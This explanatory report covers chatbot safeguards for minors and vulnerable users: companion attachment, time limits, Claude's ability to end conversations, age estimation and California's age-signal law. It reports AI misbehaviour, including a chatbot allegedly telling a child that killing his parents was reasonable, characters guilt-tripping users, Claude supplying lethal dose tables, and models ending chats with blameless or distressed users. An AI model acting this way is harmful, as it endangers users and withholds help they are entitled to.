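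Guilt made it harder for some users to leave. One said that a character acted upset whenever they announced they would be away. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot wasn't real. This supports Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's point that knowing a chatbot isn't real doesn't prevent attachment. In the farewell experiment, guilt had no measurable effect on whether people stayed, perhaps because they had only just met the chatbot.

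In other posts, users described the chatbot as part of how they coped. One kept using it instead of preparing for upcoming exams. Another had a panic attack on waking to find the site unavailable, and a third kept paying for a subscription because losing access felt unbearable. Break reminders are meant for people who have lost track of time, but these users knew how the chatbot was harming them.

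Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting conversations end naturally, without the chatbot expressing jealousy or distress, and giving users clear ways to delete its memories or start again. Unlike a timer, these changes would address the reasons people stay. Some depend on how the model replies, but the memory controls are product features.

### When a limit cuts someone off

A time limit cuts off access to the chatbot whether or not the user is ready. Before Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that losing access might make some young people more susceptible to self-harm or suicide. She asked the state to issue a public service announcement, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. The company said it had consulted experts in teenage online safety, reduced daily hours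 before the cutoff, and given users lists of other forums and mental health resources.

Some of the posts Namvarpour and colleagues studied illustrate Halpern's worry. One user said the app had helped them manage their mental health until they lost access under its age rules. Several accepted stronger protection for minors but objected to losing emotional and creative uses along with sexual content. These accounts support lowering a limit gradually and telling users in advance. They don't establish that the cutoff caused harm, and a teenager who sleeps better without the app may have no reason to post about it.

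A daily limit can close the chat on a suicidal user mid-conversation, just when they may be asking for help. The company could keep a crisis-line button on the locked screen, or let the current exchange finish when a classifier detects danger. With the second option, a teenager could learn to mention suicide to get more time. Keeping the button on the screen would take almost no effort and wouldn't reward anyone for pretending.

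Users can also talk to the chatbot about the limits themselves. According to Fortune, a lawsuit alleges that a Character.AI chatbot told a young user that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to restrictions on his screen time. If a chatbot can turn a child against a limit, a product with a timer also needs a model that won't encourage the child to fight it.

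## Chatbots that can end a conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end a chat because of what the user writes, rather than how long the chat has lasted. Anthropic built the feature mainly for the possible benefit of the model, although it looks like a safeguard against abusive users.

### How Claude ends a chat

The ability started with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in Anthropic's consumer chat apps. Besides writing a reply, the model can send the app a command called end_conversation, and the app then locks the chat. Anthropic tells Claude to use the command in only two situations:

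- The user persists with harmful requests or abuse. Claude must first try several times to steer the conversation somewhere productive, and may end it only when there is no hope left of a useful exchange.
- The user asks Claude to end the chat. Claude explains that this is permanent and asks for confirmation.

The instructions for the command also require an explicit warning, according to Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*.

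The user then sees a notice that Claude has ended the chat, with buttons for starting a new one and giving feedback. They can't send another message in that chat, but they can immediately start a new one or use their other chats. They can also edit an earlier message, which starts a new branch from that point. If someone rewrites message 12 of a 20-message chat, the new branch keeps the first 11 messages. Anthropic allowed this so that people wouldn't lose long conversations that mattered to them.

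Anthropic expected that the vast majority of users would never notice the feature, even when discussing very controversial subjects. A reporter tried to trigger it for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, but Claude kept chatting.

### Why Claude should stay when someone is in danger

Anthropic directs Claude not to end a chat when users may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Once a chat ends, Claude can't offer a crisis referral or notice signs that the danger is growing, and the user may feel that even a machine has given up on them. In conversations about suicide, Anthropic wants Claude to respond with compassion and point the user to helplines, professionals or people they trust.

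The exception is harder to apply to threats against other people. Repeated requests for help with an act of terrorism are an obvious reason to end a chat, but the person making them may also be about to hurt someone. The exception presumably applies only when the harm is "imminent", and a model has little evidence of that besides what the user types. Keeping the chat open helps only if Claude can calm the person down or somebody else reads the conversation.

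The plaintiffs in the Raine and Habib lawsuits fault ChatGPT for not ending the conversation, which suggests something close to the opposite rule. Which rule is better depends largely on what the chatbot would write next. Even an abrupt ending is better than another reply that encourages suicide or explains methods, but ending the conversation takes help away from the user if the chatbot is letting them talk and urging them to call someone.

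A model that is already giving dangerous replies is unreliable at judging whether to stop, so a separate classifier should check its replies, and the locked screen should include a crisis-line button. Anthropic's rule makes sense for a model that handles these conversations well, but it doesn't protect users when a model handles them badly.

### Precaution about the model's welfare

Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, meaning whether its interests matter for their own sake. It presents the feature as an easy precaution in case they do. A small chance of preventing real suffering may be enough to justify a measure that barely affects users, even for people who don't believe that Claude can suffer.

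Eleos, an AI welfare group, favours welfare measures that also serve other purposes, have few drawbacks and little risk, and keep options open as people learn more. On these grounds, its essay *Claude, Consciousness, and Exit Rights* tentatively supports letting Claude end conversations, although the author doubts that Claude is conscious.

Anthropic based the decision partly on tests of Opus 4 before its release. The model's system card, a technical report, describes two relevant tests. In the first, an automated tool screened 250,000 conversations between real users and an early version of the model. It found signs of distress in 1,382 of them (0.55%) and signs of extreme happiness in 1,787 (0.71%). The most common cause of apparent distress was repeated requests for harmful or graphic content, and the distress seemed to build up when users persisted after a refusal. Repeated failure at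 technical tasks was another cause.

In the second test, a program based on Claude played 850 simulated users, and Opus 4 could end the conversation at any point. It did so most often when users asked for harmful or sexual content or help with violating someone's privacy, and least often when they asked for coding help, legal advice or explanations. In one sample conversation, it ended the chat after two insulting messages, much sooner than the released version is supposed to.

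These results are consistent with Claude having a real aversion to harmful conversations, but its training could explain them more simply. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, and leaving a conversation may just be an extension of refusing. Claude's distressed-sounding replies may imitate how people write when someone harasses them. Anthropic asked readers to interpret the findings with "extreme caution".

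Some of the evidence differs for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 5*, an online summary of that model's welfare assessment, reports that negative expressions did not build up over simulated conversations the way they had with Opus 4 and 4.1. *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse* (Mehta, 2026) quotes the assessment as finding that, when asked directly, the model usually preferred to try to help abusive users rather than leave.

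*Claude's Right to Die* (Goldstein and Lederman, 2025) argues that the feature could harm what it is meant to protect. "Claude" could refer to the trained model, which runs many conversations at once, or to an instance, which exists only in one conversation. The two philosophers think an instance is the better candidate for having interests, because instances don't share information and can pursue conflicting goals. If an instance survives only as long as its beliefs and desires continue, the end of the chat is roughly the end of its life. Anthropic would then be offering the instance death, presented as a harmless exit, without informed consent.

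The ability to edit earlier messages doesn't fully answer the critics, who compare it to resetting a person to who they were in 2015. But they acknowledge that their argument applies equally to every chat a user abandons. Users surely abandon far more chats than Claude ends. The critics also accept that a saved chat may be more like dreamless sleep if someone later resumes it. Anthropic could address their narrower complaint about consent by explaining these possibilities in the instructions for the command.

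None of this concerns the welfare of users. Anthropic says only that the feature also has "broader relevance to model alignment and safeguards", so any claim that it benefits users needs separate evidence.

### When models leave if they can

Ensign and colleagues studied whether other models would also leave conversations. Fish works for Anthropic, and Ensign took part in its fellowship programme. They gave models three ways out:

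| Way of leaving | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The model sends a command | A model may lose track of the option in a long chat |
| Code word | The model writes a set word in its reply | The word is hard to remove from what the user sees |
| Direct question | A temporary message after each reply asks whether the model wants to go on | The order of the two options can change the answer |

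In one test, three openly available models took over real conversations between people and ChatGPT's models. The three models left between 0.28% and 32% of these conversations, depending on the model and the method of leaving.

The researchers think these rates are overestimates for two reasons. Models left up to four times as often when a different model had written the earlier replies, which nobody has fully explained. The direct question also produced false positives. Of 8,319 cases in which Qwen2.5-7B seemed to choose to leave, 22% were misunderstandings. In many of them, the user had asked for a translation or a rewording, and the model treated the question about leaving as more text to translate or reword. After allowing for both problems, the researchers estimate that the real range is 0.06% to 7%.

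That is still a more than hundredfold difference. How a model could leave also affected which prompts made it leave, so it is hard to read the results as one stable preference. The researchers reply that human preferences also shift with the wording of a question. That may defend the idea that models have preferences, but a company still can't use one model's rate to predict how often another will end conversations.

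The team also wrote 1,630 test prompts to compare a wider range of models. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for openly available ones. Most of the prompts were harmful requests and all were single messages, so this test didn't cover the persistent abuse for which Anthropic designed its feature. The team also told the models in the instructions that their choice wouldn't affect the conversation.

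The most useful result for safety is that models sometimes leave a conversation without having refused anything. This happened in up to 13% of the real conversations. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safety training, tended to make two of the models refuse less but leave more. With some jailbreaks, a model left without refusing in as many as 34% of cases, compared with 2% or less normally. If the same pattern holds for the larger models in commercial chatbots, letting them leave could stop some harmful conversations that they fail to refuse.

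But some models also ended conversations with users who had done nothing wrong. Qwen sometimes did so after a user correctly pointed out its mistake. Messages in capital letters, mental health concerns and talk of writer's block could also prompt an exit, and Qwen's stated reason was that it found such emotional topics difficult. A consumer chatbot that behaved this way would stop responding to some of the people who most need it to continue.

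### Later Claude models and other companies

Mehta tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in May 2026, using instructions that paraphrased Anthropic's published rules. The simulated users followed fixed scripts of five to eight messages and never backed down.

| What the simulated user did | Chats that Claude ended |
|---|---|
| Asked Claude to end the chat | 12 of 12 |
| Kept making harmful requests | 8 of 16 |
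| Sent pointless messages over and over | 2 of 8 |
| Was rude but wanted help with a task | 2 of 12 |
| Hurled insults | 0 of 16 |
| Insisted that Claude existed to serve them | 0 of 12 |
| Pressed Claude not to leave, out of emotional dependence | 0 of 12 |
| Was in severe distress | 0 of 8 |

Claude followed the exception for people in danger in all eight conversations, but that is a very small sample. A model that wrongly ended 30% of such chats would still have about a 6% chance of ending none of the eight. The test was also fairly easy, because these users openly described their distress and begged Claude to stay. A harder test would involve someone who hides the danger, or who is both suicidal and abusive.

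Claude's replies to insults were slightly more appeasing when it had a command to end the conversation, by 0.47 points on a five-point scale, though the plausible range runs from almost zero to 0.92. The command also doesn't help if the model fails to recognise that a conversation has become dangerous. In one conversation, Claude neither refused nor left, and gave a self-described medical student a table of lethal painkiller doses.

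Anthropic has since extended the ability to Claude Code, its programming tool, according to the web version of Mehta's paper, *AI Can Hang Up Now It Still Takes the Abuse*. The company has also changed what it tells Claude about abuse. Its April 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 recommended staying steadily helpful to abusive users (Anthropic, *System Prompts*, 2026). Claude Fable 5's instructions let it end a chat after a single warning. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) noticed in September that Fable 5.1's instructions had dropped that rule and returned to wording close to April's.

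Fable 5.1 can still end chats. When Willison asked the model about this, its reply described several attempts at redirection and then a clear warning before a chat ends. According to the reply, these rules are in a part of the model's instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish. Models can be wrong about their own instructions, but this description closely matches the 2025 announcement.

Some chatbots could end conversations before Claude could. Microsoft's Bing chatbot closed chats when a classifier flagged them, and its instructions reportedly also required it to stop responding during confrontations. Users complained that it ended chats too often. Auren, a personal-growth app that runs on Claude, can block a user permanently or for a period the model chooses. In May 2026, Mehta found no publicly documented equivalent from OpenAI, Google or Meta.

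No public figures seem to exist for how often Claude ends real chats or how often it does so by mistake. AI Productivity's *Claude Keeps Cutting Off Conversations Mid-Task, Users Report* describes complaints that Opus 4.8 ended chats during mundane work such as formatting a document. These are anecdotes, but Anthropic could easily check them by publishing how often Claude ends chats and what share of those endings users dispute.

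### Encouraging belief in a conscious chatbot

Some critics worry less about chats being ended wrongly than about what the feature suggests to users. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Against Treating Chatbots as Conscious*, an essay by a consciousness researcher, argues that AI that seems conscious may trigger delusions, and criticises the growing interest in giving chatbots a right to leave. Because Claude's developer talks about the model's distress, a notice that Claude has ended the chat could strengthen a user's belief that it is conscious.

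Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes a study of 19 people's harmful chatbot conversations in which some users thought they had found a uniquely conscious chatbot. The study doesn't establish that an exit feature would cause or worsen this belief. A model that flatters the user and plays along for months seems a more likely cause than a feature most people never see.

Anthropic could reduce the risk by changing the notice to "This chat is closed because of repeated abuse." That wording would protect the model just as well without suggesting that it chose to leave. The company could still explain its welfare reasons publicly.

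### Easy restarts and wrongful endings

The feature offers little protection against someone determined to get harmful material, because a user can open a new chat within seconds. Editing an earlier message is even easier, because it keeps the conversation the user has already built up. These workarounds matter less when the feature is used as a welfare measure, because the troubling part of the chat is over and a user who wants to continue the abuse has to start it again.

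A new chat does at least clear the long history, as Bing's session cap did. To stop misuse, a service could go further and disable edits in chats that ended over dangerous requests, or use timeouts that get longer with each serious offence, as Auren does. But stronger penalties would do more harm when applied by mistake.

For most people, a mistaken ending is a small nuisance under Anthropic's current design. But mistakes could easily outnumber correct endings. If a service has 1,000 chats with merely frustrated users for every 100 with persistent harmful requests, then at the rates in Mehta's small test, Claude would correctly end 50 of the harmful chats and wrongly end about 170 of the frustrated ones. This may be acceptable if each mistake delays a programmer by ten seconds, but not if one of the frustrated users is suicidal and has been swearing at Claude because nothing it suggests is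 helping.

The service doesn't have to rely on the model to recognise that person. Once the crisis classifier has flagged a chat, the app could disable the end_conversation command for the rest of it. This would have little downside, since a false flag would only keep Claude in an unpleasant conversation for longer.

### Delusional and dependent conversations

When the feature launched, VICE introduced it by describing someone who came out of a 40-hour chat with a god complex, and pointed out that a human conversation partner could walk away. The comparison is appealing because chatbots can amplify a user's distorted beliefs over many messages. Ending the chat would at least interrupt this, and a new chat might start without the story built up in the old one, unless the chatbot's memory carried it over.

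However, Anthropic's feature is badly suited to these conversations. Claude is meant to end conversations after abuse or harmful requests, but a user who believes he has made a historic discovery with its help may be polite and grateful throughout. Claude would also have to recognise a delusion that it has been reinforcing. If it can do that, it can stop agreeing and explain its concerns, as Anthropic already instructs it to do. An unexplained ending might even confirm the delusion. For example, a user who thinks Claude is conscious could conclude that Anthropic had silenced it.

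Dependent users are likely to feel rejected when a chatbot ends a conversation. Some of the teenagers whose posts Namvarpour and colleagues studied were distressed just because a companion site was unavailable, and having the chatbot end the conversation could hurt more. Claude ended none of the chats with Mehta's simulated dependent users, so they never faced this. A planned limit with advance notice would be kinder than a sudden exit, because the user would know that the chatbot wasn't reacting to them.

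Smaller interventions may work better in both cases. The model could end a role-play without ending the chat, or not invite another message. Claude Fable 5's instructions included a rule against asking users to keep talking. According to an automated summary that Willison published, Fable 5.1's instructions no longer include that rule, although it may remain in the unpublished part.

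## Estimating a user's age

Character.AI's daily limit and OpenAI's alerts to parents apply only to minors, so they don't cover a teenager whom the service mistakes for an adult. Companies therefore need age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age or age group. Chatbot services use four main methods and often combine them.

| Method | Input | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
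| Stated birth date | A date the user types at sign-up | An exact but unchecked age | A child can lie |
| Age prediction | The account's behaviour | The likelihood that the user is a minor | Mistakes near 18, and analysis of everyone's use |
| Age verification | A selfie or an identity document | An estimated age from a selfie, or a birth date from a document | Sensitive data, and people who have no document |
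| Signal from the operating system or app store | An age that someone entered for the device's main user | An age bracket, such as 13 to 15 | Nobody has to check the entry |

In *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on age signals, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says that identity documents are more reliable than stated birth dates, but that users may have to send them to dozens of platforms and many adolescents have none. Estimating age from behaviour or a face avoids the need for documents but is least accurate around the ages that matter most.

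Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) compares methods by their accuracy, how well they resist cheating, how much privacy they preserve, and whether people who are old enough can get in. A strict passport check, for example, would be hard to cheat but would shut out every adult without a passport.

### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. Anyone who gives an age under 18 at sign-up automatically gets extra protections. For other accounts, a model estimates whether the user is probably a minor. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, its patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. The current help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about.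 Algebra questions every weekday evening suggest a pupil, but they could also come from a maths teacher.

ChatGPT defaults to the teenage version when the model isn't confident or lacks information. The break-even formula supports this choice. If leaving a minor in the adult version does four times as much harm as restricting an adult, the service should restrict any account with more than a 20% chance of belonging to a minor. OpenAI doesn't disclose its actual threshold.

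The prediction can change, so someone who has used the adult version for months may be moved to the teenage one. The account stays active, and the user gets an email and a prompt to prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document, or both. It deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a birth date or an age estimate.

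After a successful check, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. Adults can therefore end the monitoring by showing Persona their face or a document. But a 16-year-old who fools the selfie check also turns off the system that might have caught the mistake later.

Age prediction reached the European Union later than other places. In January, OpenAI said it would arrive there "in the coming weeks". *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots*, also from OpenAI, described it as coming "soon". The current help page includes rules for Italy, where Persona may require both a selfie and a document, so the feature has evidently reached at least part of the EU.

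### Anthropic and Character.AI

Anthropic requires Claude's consumer users to be at least 18. Users confirm this when they open an account, and Anthropic disables the account if it detects signs that the user is a minor. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the user can appeal through the verification company Yoti with a selfie, a document or Yoti's own identity app. Anthropic receives only a pass or fail result, and Yoti deletes the images as soon as it has checked the user's age.

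A false positive does more harm at Anthropic than at OpenAI. ChatGPT restricts some content and features for an adult it mistakes for a teenager, while Anthropic disables the adult's whole account until an appeal succeeds. By the same formula, Anthropic should want stronger evidence before acting, which would leave more teenagers undetected.

Character.AI needed age assurance to end open-ended chat for minors in November 2025. The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats* reported that the company's own model infers age from the kinds of characters a user chooses, along with other data from the site and third parties. Character choice is a plausible but unreliable clue, since many adults like stories set in schools.

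A user who disputes the result can take a selfie, and Persona asks for a document only if the selfie fails, according to PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025). Most users therefore don't have to upload a document. But a rule against minors protects few of them where the service doesn't yet check ages, and users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand reported seeing no checks in late November. Some American adults never saw one either.

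### How often age prediction fails

The best-known error rate for ChatGPT's age estimation comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI's system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week. If the 12% applies to all of them, the system would misclassify about 12 million minors. Sherwood News gave the same error rate.

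OpenAI's own descriptions of the system give no error rates, including the rate at which it puts adults in the teenage version. Without that rate, the 12% figure provides little evidence of the model's quality, because any system can miss fewer minors by restricting more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults placed in the teenage version, who also worried that correcting the mistake would compromise their privacy.

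As an illustration, suppose a service has 100 million accounts, 10% of which belong to minors. Its model catches 90% of the minors and mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. It therefore puts 9 million minors and 4.5 million adults in teen mode and misses 1 million minors. A third of the people in teen mode are adults, even though the model is right about 95% of adults, because the service has nine adults for every minor.

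| Threshold | Minors caught | Adults misplaced | Minors missed | Accounts in teen mode | Share of them that belong to adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 80% | 2% | 2 million | 9.8 million | 18% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 1 million | 13.5 million | 33% |
| Lower | 95% | 12% | 500,000 | 20.3 million | 53% |

Lowering the threshold protects more minors, but each step restricts more adults per additional minor than the last. Moving from the higher threshold to the middle one protects a million more minors and restricts 2.7 million more adults, or about three adults for each minor. Moving to the lower threshold protects another 500,000 minors and restricts 6.3 million more adults, or nearly 13 for each minor. The last step makes sense only if missing a minor is at least 13 times as harmful as restricting an adult.

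Appeals correct some of these errors. At the middle threshold, if half of the misplaced adults prove their age, the share of teen-mode users who are adults falls from 33% to 20%. Some minors will appeal too. If 10% of the minors in teen mode try a selfie check, and it wrongly passes 7% of those who try, 63,000 will get the adult version. So the overall result depends on how accurate the selfie check is.

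### How accurate selfie checks are

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) independently tests facial age estimation algorithms. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested them on about eleven million official photographs. The August 2025 update of the report covers Yoti, which Anthropic uses, but not Persona, which OpenAI and Character.AI use.

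One of NIST's tests, Challenge-25, resembles the rule some shops use when selling alcohol. Anyone who looks at least 25 passes, and everyone else needs other proof of age. The margin above the minimum age is necessary because the estimates are rough. On photographs from immigration offices, the newest Yoti algorithm tested was wrong by an average of 3.3 years for people aged 18 to 24.

The table compares that algorithm with the ones that passed the fewest and the most 17-year-olds. The adults are aged 18 to 71, and each age counts equally.

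| Algorithm | 17-year-olds passed, limit of 25 | 17-year-olds passed, limit of 28 | Adults stopped, limit of 25 | Adults stopped, limit of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 1.9% | 0.7% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Yoti | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 52.2% | 26.3% | 4.8% | 10.7% |

Raising the age limit from 25 to 28 cuts Yoti's errors on 17-year-olds by more than two-thirds but stops many more adults. The choice of supplier matters even more, because the weakest algorithm passed more than half of 17-year-olds at a limit of 25.

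The youngest adults also fail facial age checks more often than averages for all adults suggest. With a limit of 25, Yoti's algorithm passed only 8.7% of 18-year-olds and 24% of 20-year-olds, so most people of those ages would need another form of proof. Age prediction probably also mistakes them for minors more often than it does older adults. A 19-year-old student could fail both checks for much the same reason and then need a document. OpenAI and Anthropic don't say in their help pages how old a user has to look to pass.

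Errors also differ between groups. This table shows the share of 17-year-olds whom Yoti's algorithm judged to be 25 or over, by sex and region of birth, which NIST uses as a rough stand-in for ethnicity:

| Region of birth | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 11% | 1.2% |
| East Asia | 12% | 2.0% |
| Eastern Europe | 5% | 0.6% |

These rates have margins of error of up to three percentage points, but the gap between girls and boys in East Africa and East Asia is much larger. A selfie check with this algorithm would therefore protect girls less well. Most of the other algorithms also passed more girls than boys, though a few passed more boys in some regions.

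Biometric age estimation is improving. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, the lowest false positive rate for Challenge-25 in NIST's May 2026 results was Dermalog's 1.7%, and the newest algorithms had smaller gaps between demographic groups. Entrust's algorithm wrongly stopped 6.0% of women, the lowest rate for women so far, and 12.8% of men, the second-lowest for men.

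Real selfies may give worse results than NIST's office photographs. On webcam pictures from border crossings, Yoti's average error for young adults rose from 3.3 to 4.3 years. The tests also left out make-up, disguises and repeated attempts. In a one-minute video of one of the researchers, the estimates varied as he talked, smiled and frowned, which suggests that trying again can help a user pass. If each attempt gave a 17-year-old an independent 6.7% chance of passing, ten attempts would give a 50% chance. The true figure is probably lower because every attempt shows the same face, but a service should still limit retries.

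### California's age signal

California's Digital Age Assurance Act takes a different approach, in which a parent can enter a child's age once and every app can use it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act, also known as AB 1043, in October 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. He signed amendments to it in September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), the system works as follows:

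1. When someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system asks the account holder for the age or birth date of the device's main user. The account holder must be an adult or the child's parent or guardian.
2. The operating system turns the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When the user downloads and opens an app, its developer must request the bracket from the operating system or the app store. The signal carries the bracket but not the birth date.
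4. From then on, the law treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal.

The developer must rely on the bracket unless it has "clear and convincing information" of its own that the user's age is different. The Act's examples are ages that an account holder has provided. It is unclear whether a behavioural prediction would qualify, so a company whose model indicates that a user in an adult bracket may be 15 may not know whether the law requires it to follow the prediction or the bracket.

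Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. By July 2027, devices that people set up before that year must offer a way to enter an age.

The signal is still a stated age, but it often comes from a parent rather than a child who wants to get past an age check. That should make it more accurate for children whose parents set up their phones. It won't help when a teenager sets up a phone alone and claims to be an adult. It also won't help when a teenager borrows a parent's laptop, because the signal describes the device's main user. The Act exempts companies from liability when someone else uses a shared device.

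Anthropic already uses such signals. According to its *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, Claude's mobile app blocks users in some US states with similar laws if Apple's or Google's app store reports them as under 18. Anthropic can't correct a wrong age, so the user has to ask Apple or Google to do it. If a parent set the age through a family account, an adult user may need that parent's help to regain access.

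### Why browsers escape the signal

A developer must request the signal when someone downloads and opens its app, but a person who types a chatbot's address into a browser does neither. The browser is itself an app and may receive an age bracket, but the Act doesn't require it to pass the bracket to the websites people visit.

Legislators tried twice to close this gap. The 2025 bill originally covered any online service, but its author, Buffy Wicks, removed websites because of technical and policy complications. In April 2026, committee amendments would have required browsers to pass the signal to websites that must verify age. The trade group TechNet had objected that websites, unlike apps, have no uniform way to carry out such duties. The final amendments left browsers out.

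If a developer has received an age signal through its app, the law also treats it as knowing the user's age range when that person logs in to its website from the same device. A teenager with the ChatGPT app therefore can't avoid being placed in an age range by logging in through the phone's browser. But a teenager who never installs the app can avoid it, and may well use ChatGPT that way for homework on a school laptop.

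California's second companion-chatbot law requires operators to use another method when the age signal can't establish a user's age, unless they give every user the protections meant for minors. Eichen and Leong (2026) note in *Adam's Law* that the state's proposed rules for those cases would allow facial age estimates and identity documents, but not a user's own statement of their age. Browser users could therefore face more intrusive checks than app users, although the signal was meant to spare people such checks.

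### Privacy objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes all age checks as a condition of using the internet. EFF (2026) argues that the checks link people's offline identities to what they do online and create data that can be leaked, stolen or misused. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* cites a data breach at the chat platform Discord as an example of what can happen when individual services run their own age checks.

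OpenAI concedes part of the objection. It called its plans for age prediction and possible identity checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff", according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. It can also argue that prediction reduces the number of people who have to submit a face scan or an identity document. In the worked example, 4.5 million adults wrongly classed as minors would have a reason to do so, compared with 90 million if the service checked everyone. However, the model analyses the habits of all 100 million users, most of whom will never notice.

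Smaller companies may be a greater concern. *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that Character.AI's privacy terms let it share data with advertising partners, and warns that poorer firms could be tempted to use age data to sell more targeted ads. Character.AI says it never sees the identity documents users upload, but that statement doesn't cover ages it infers itself.

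A device signal avoids many of these objections because each app receives only the user's age bracket. IEEE Standards Association's *California’s Online Age Verification Bill* notes that the California law doesn't require identity documents or biometric scans. EFF argues that the threat of fines will push operating system makers and app stores to verify ages anyway.

That could happen, but the Act's text gives them less reason to than EFF suggests. A company that makes a good-faith effort to comply isn't liable for a wrong signal, and the Act doesn't require any personal information beyond what the signal needs. Chatbot operators face more pressure to verify, as they have separate duties towards minors.

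### Free-speech objections

EFF also considers the California law unconstitutional. EFF's *A.B. 1043's Internet Age Gates Hurt Everyone* (2026) argues that once a developer officially knows a user is a minor, it may become liable under other laws and respond by blocking young people from lawful material. EFF dropped its opposition to the 2026 amendments after legislators removed browsers and exempted open-source operating systems, but it still objects to the underlying Act.

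The Act doesn't order any app to block anyone. It requires developers to use the signal to comply with other applicable laws, so its defenders can argue that any dispute over censorship belongs with those laws. That argument is only partly convincing, because a signal that makes it easy to identify minors also makes it easy to exclude them, and a company may find exclusion the simplest way to avoid the cost of serving them safely.

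The state legislature has already considered this risk. The Motion Picture Association asked it to let developers block downloads by minors instead of complying with the Act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that any developer could then bar minors to avoid legal work, which would severely limit minors' access to valuable content and take the decision away from families. But the Act does not stop a company from setting its own minimum age, as Anthropic does. A 17-year-old who loses access to Claude avoids any conversation with it that might have harmed her, but she also loses its help with physics.

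### Age checks and adult content

OpenAI's age prediction also has a commercial purpose. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted ChatGPT to "treat adult users like adults" and to allow erotica. The company told Fortune (2025) that adults would be able to prove their age to unlock adult features. When age prediction launched three months later, Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the company was preparing to allow adult content. The planned "adult mode" would permit sexual text but not explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

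OpenAI's council of wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the company's planned "adult mode" in January 2026. Sherwood News reported that the advisers feared a "sexy suicide coach", and that people inside the company were also alarmed about emotional dependence and mistakes in age estimation. *OpenAI’s delayed ‘adult mode’ underscores the challenges of age-gating AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed a second delay on 6 March. The Decoder later described the postponement as indefinite, although OpenAI said that adult mode was still coming.

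Allowing adult content makes it more harmful for the system to mistake a minor for an adult. The minor could get sexual role-play with a chatbot that remembers them, instead of the ordinary version of ChatGPT, which has its own restrictions. The threshold for treating a user as a minor, even if it was right before the change, would then be too high. Lowering it would put more adults into teen mode just as OpenAI promised them more freedom. OpenAI would also lose ad revenue, because it shows no ads in accounts it treats as under 18.

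A safer design would keep adult content off for everyone until they pass a separate check. A minor would then have to get past both age prediction and the selfie check. With a 12% miss rate for age prediction and a 6.7% error rate for the selfie check, fewer than 1% of minors would get through if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a 17-year-old who behaves like an adult online may also look like one. Requiring ID would reduce the risk further, but every adult who wanted the feature would have to link their identity to a request for erotica.

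## Parental controls and separate versions for teenagers

Once a company identifies a user as a minor, it can block them, give them a restricted version of the chatbot, or let a parent choose the restrictions. OpenAI combines the last two. It gives the restricted version to every ChatGPT account it believes belongs to a teenager, and a parent who links their account to the teenager's can tighten or loosen some of the restrictions.

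### Linking a parent's account

Either the parent or the teenager can send the invitation, by text or email, and nothing changes until the other accepts. A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian. OpenAI then gives the parent a page of settings, including these:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Filter for sensitive content | On |
| Memory | On, except in some regions |
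| Voice mode | On |
| Creating and editing images | On |
| Use of the teenager's chats to improve OpenAI's models | On |
| Health, a feature that can connect to the teenager's health data | On where available |
| Study mode for new chats | Off |
| Quiet hours, which block ChatGPT at set times | Off |

A parent who links the accounts and changes nothing gets the content filter and the safety alerts, but no quiet hours. OpenAI can also use the child's conversations to improve its models. Fairplay (2025), a children's advocacy group, complained shortly before the controls launched that OpenAI had said nothing about limiting the data it collects from teenagers. Parents can now turn off the use of chats for training, but they have to find the setting first.

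The teenager can see these settings but can't change them while the accounts are linked. Some changes take a while to work, and some apply only to new conversations.

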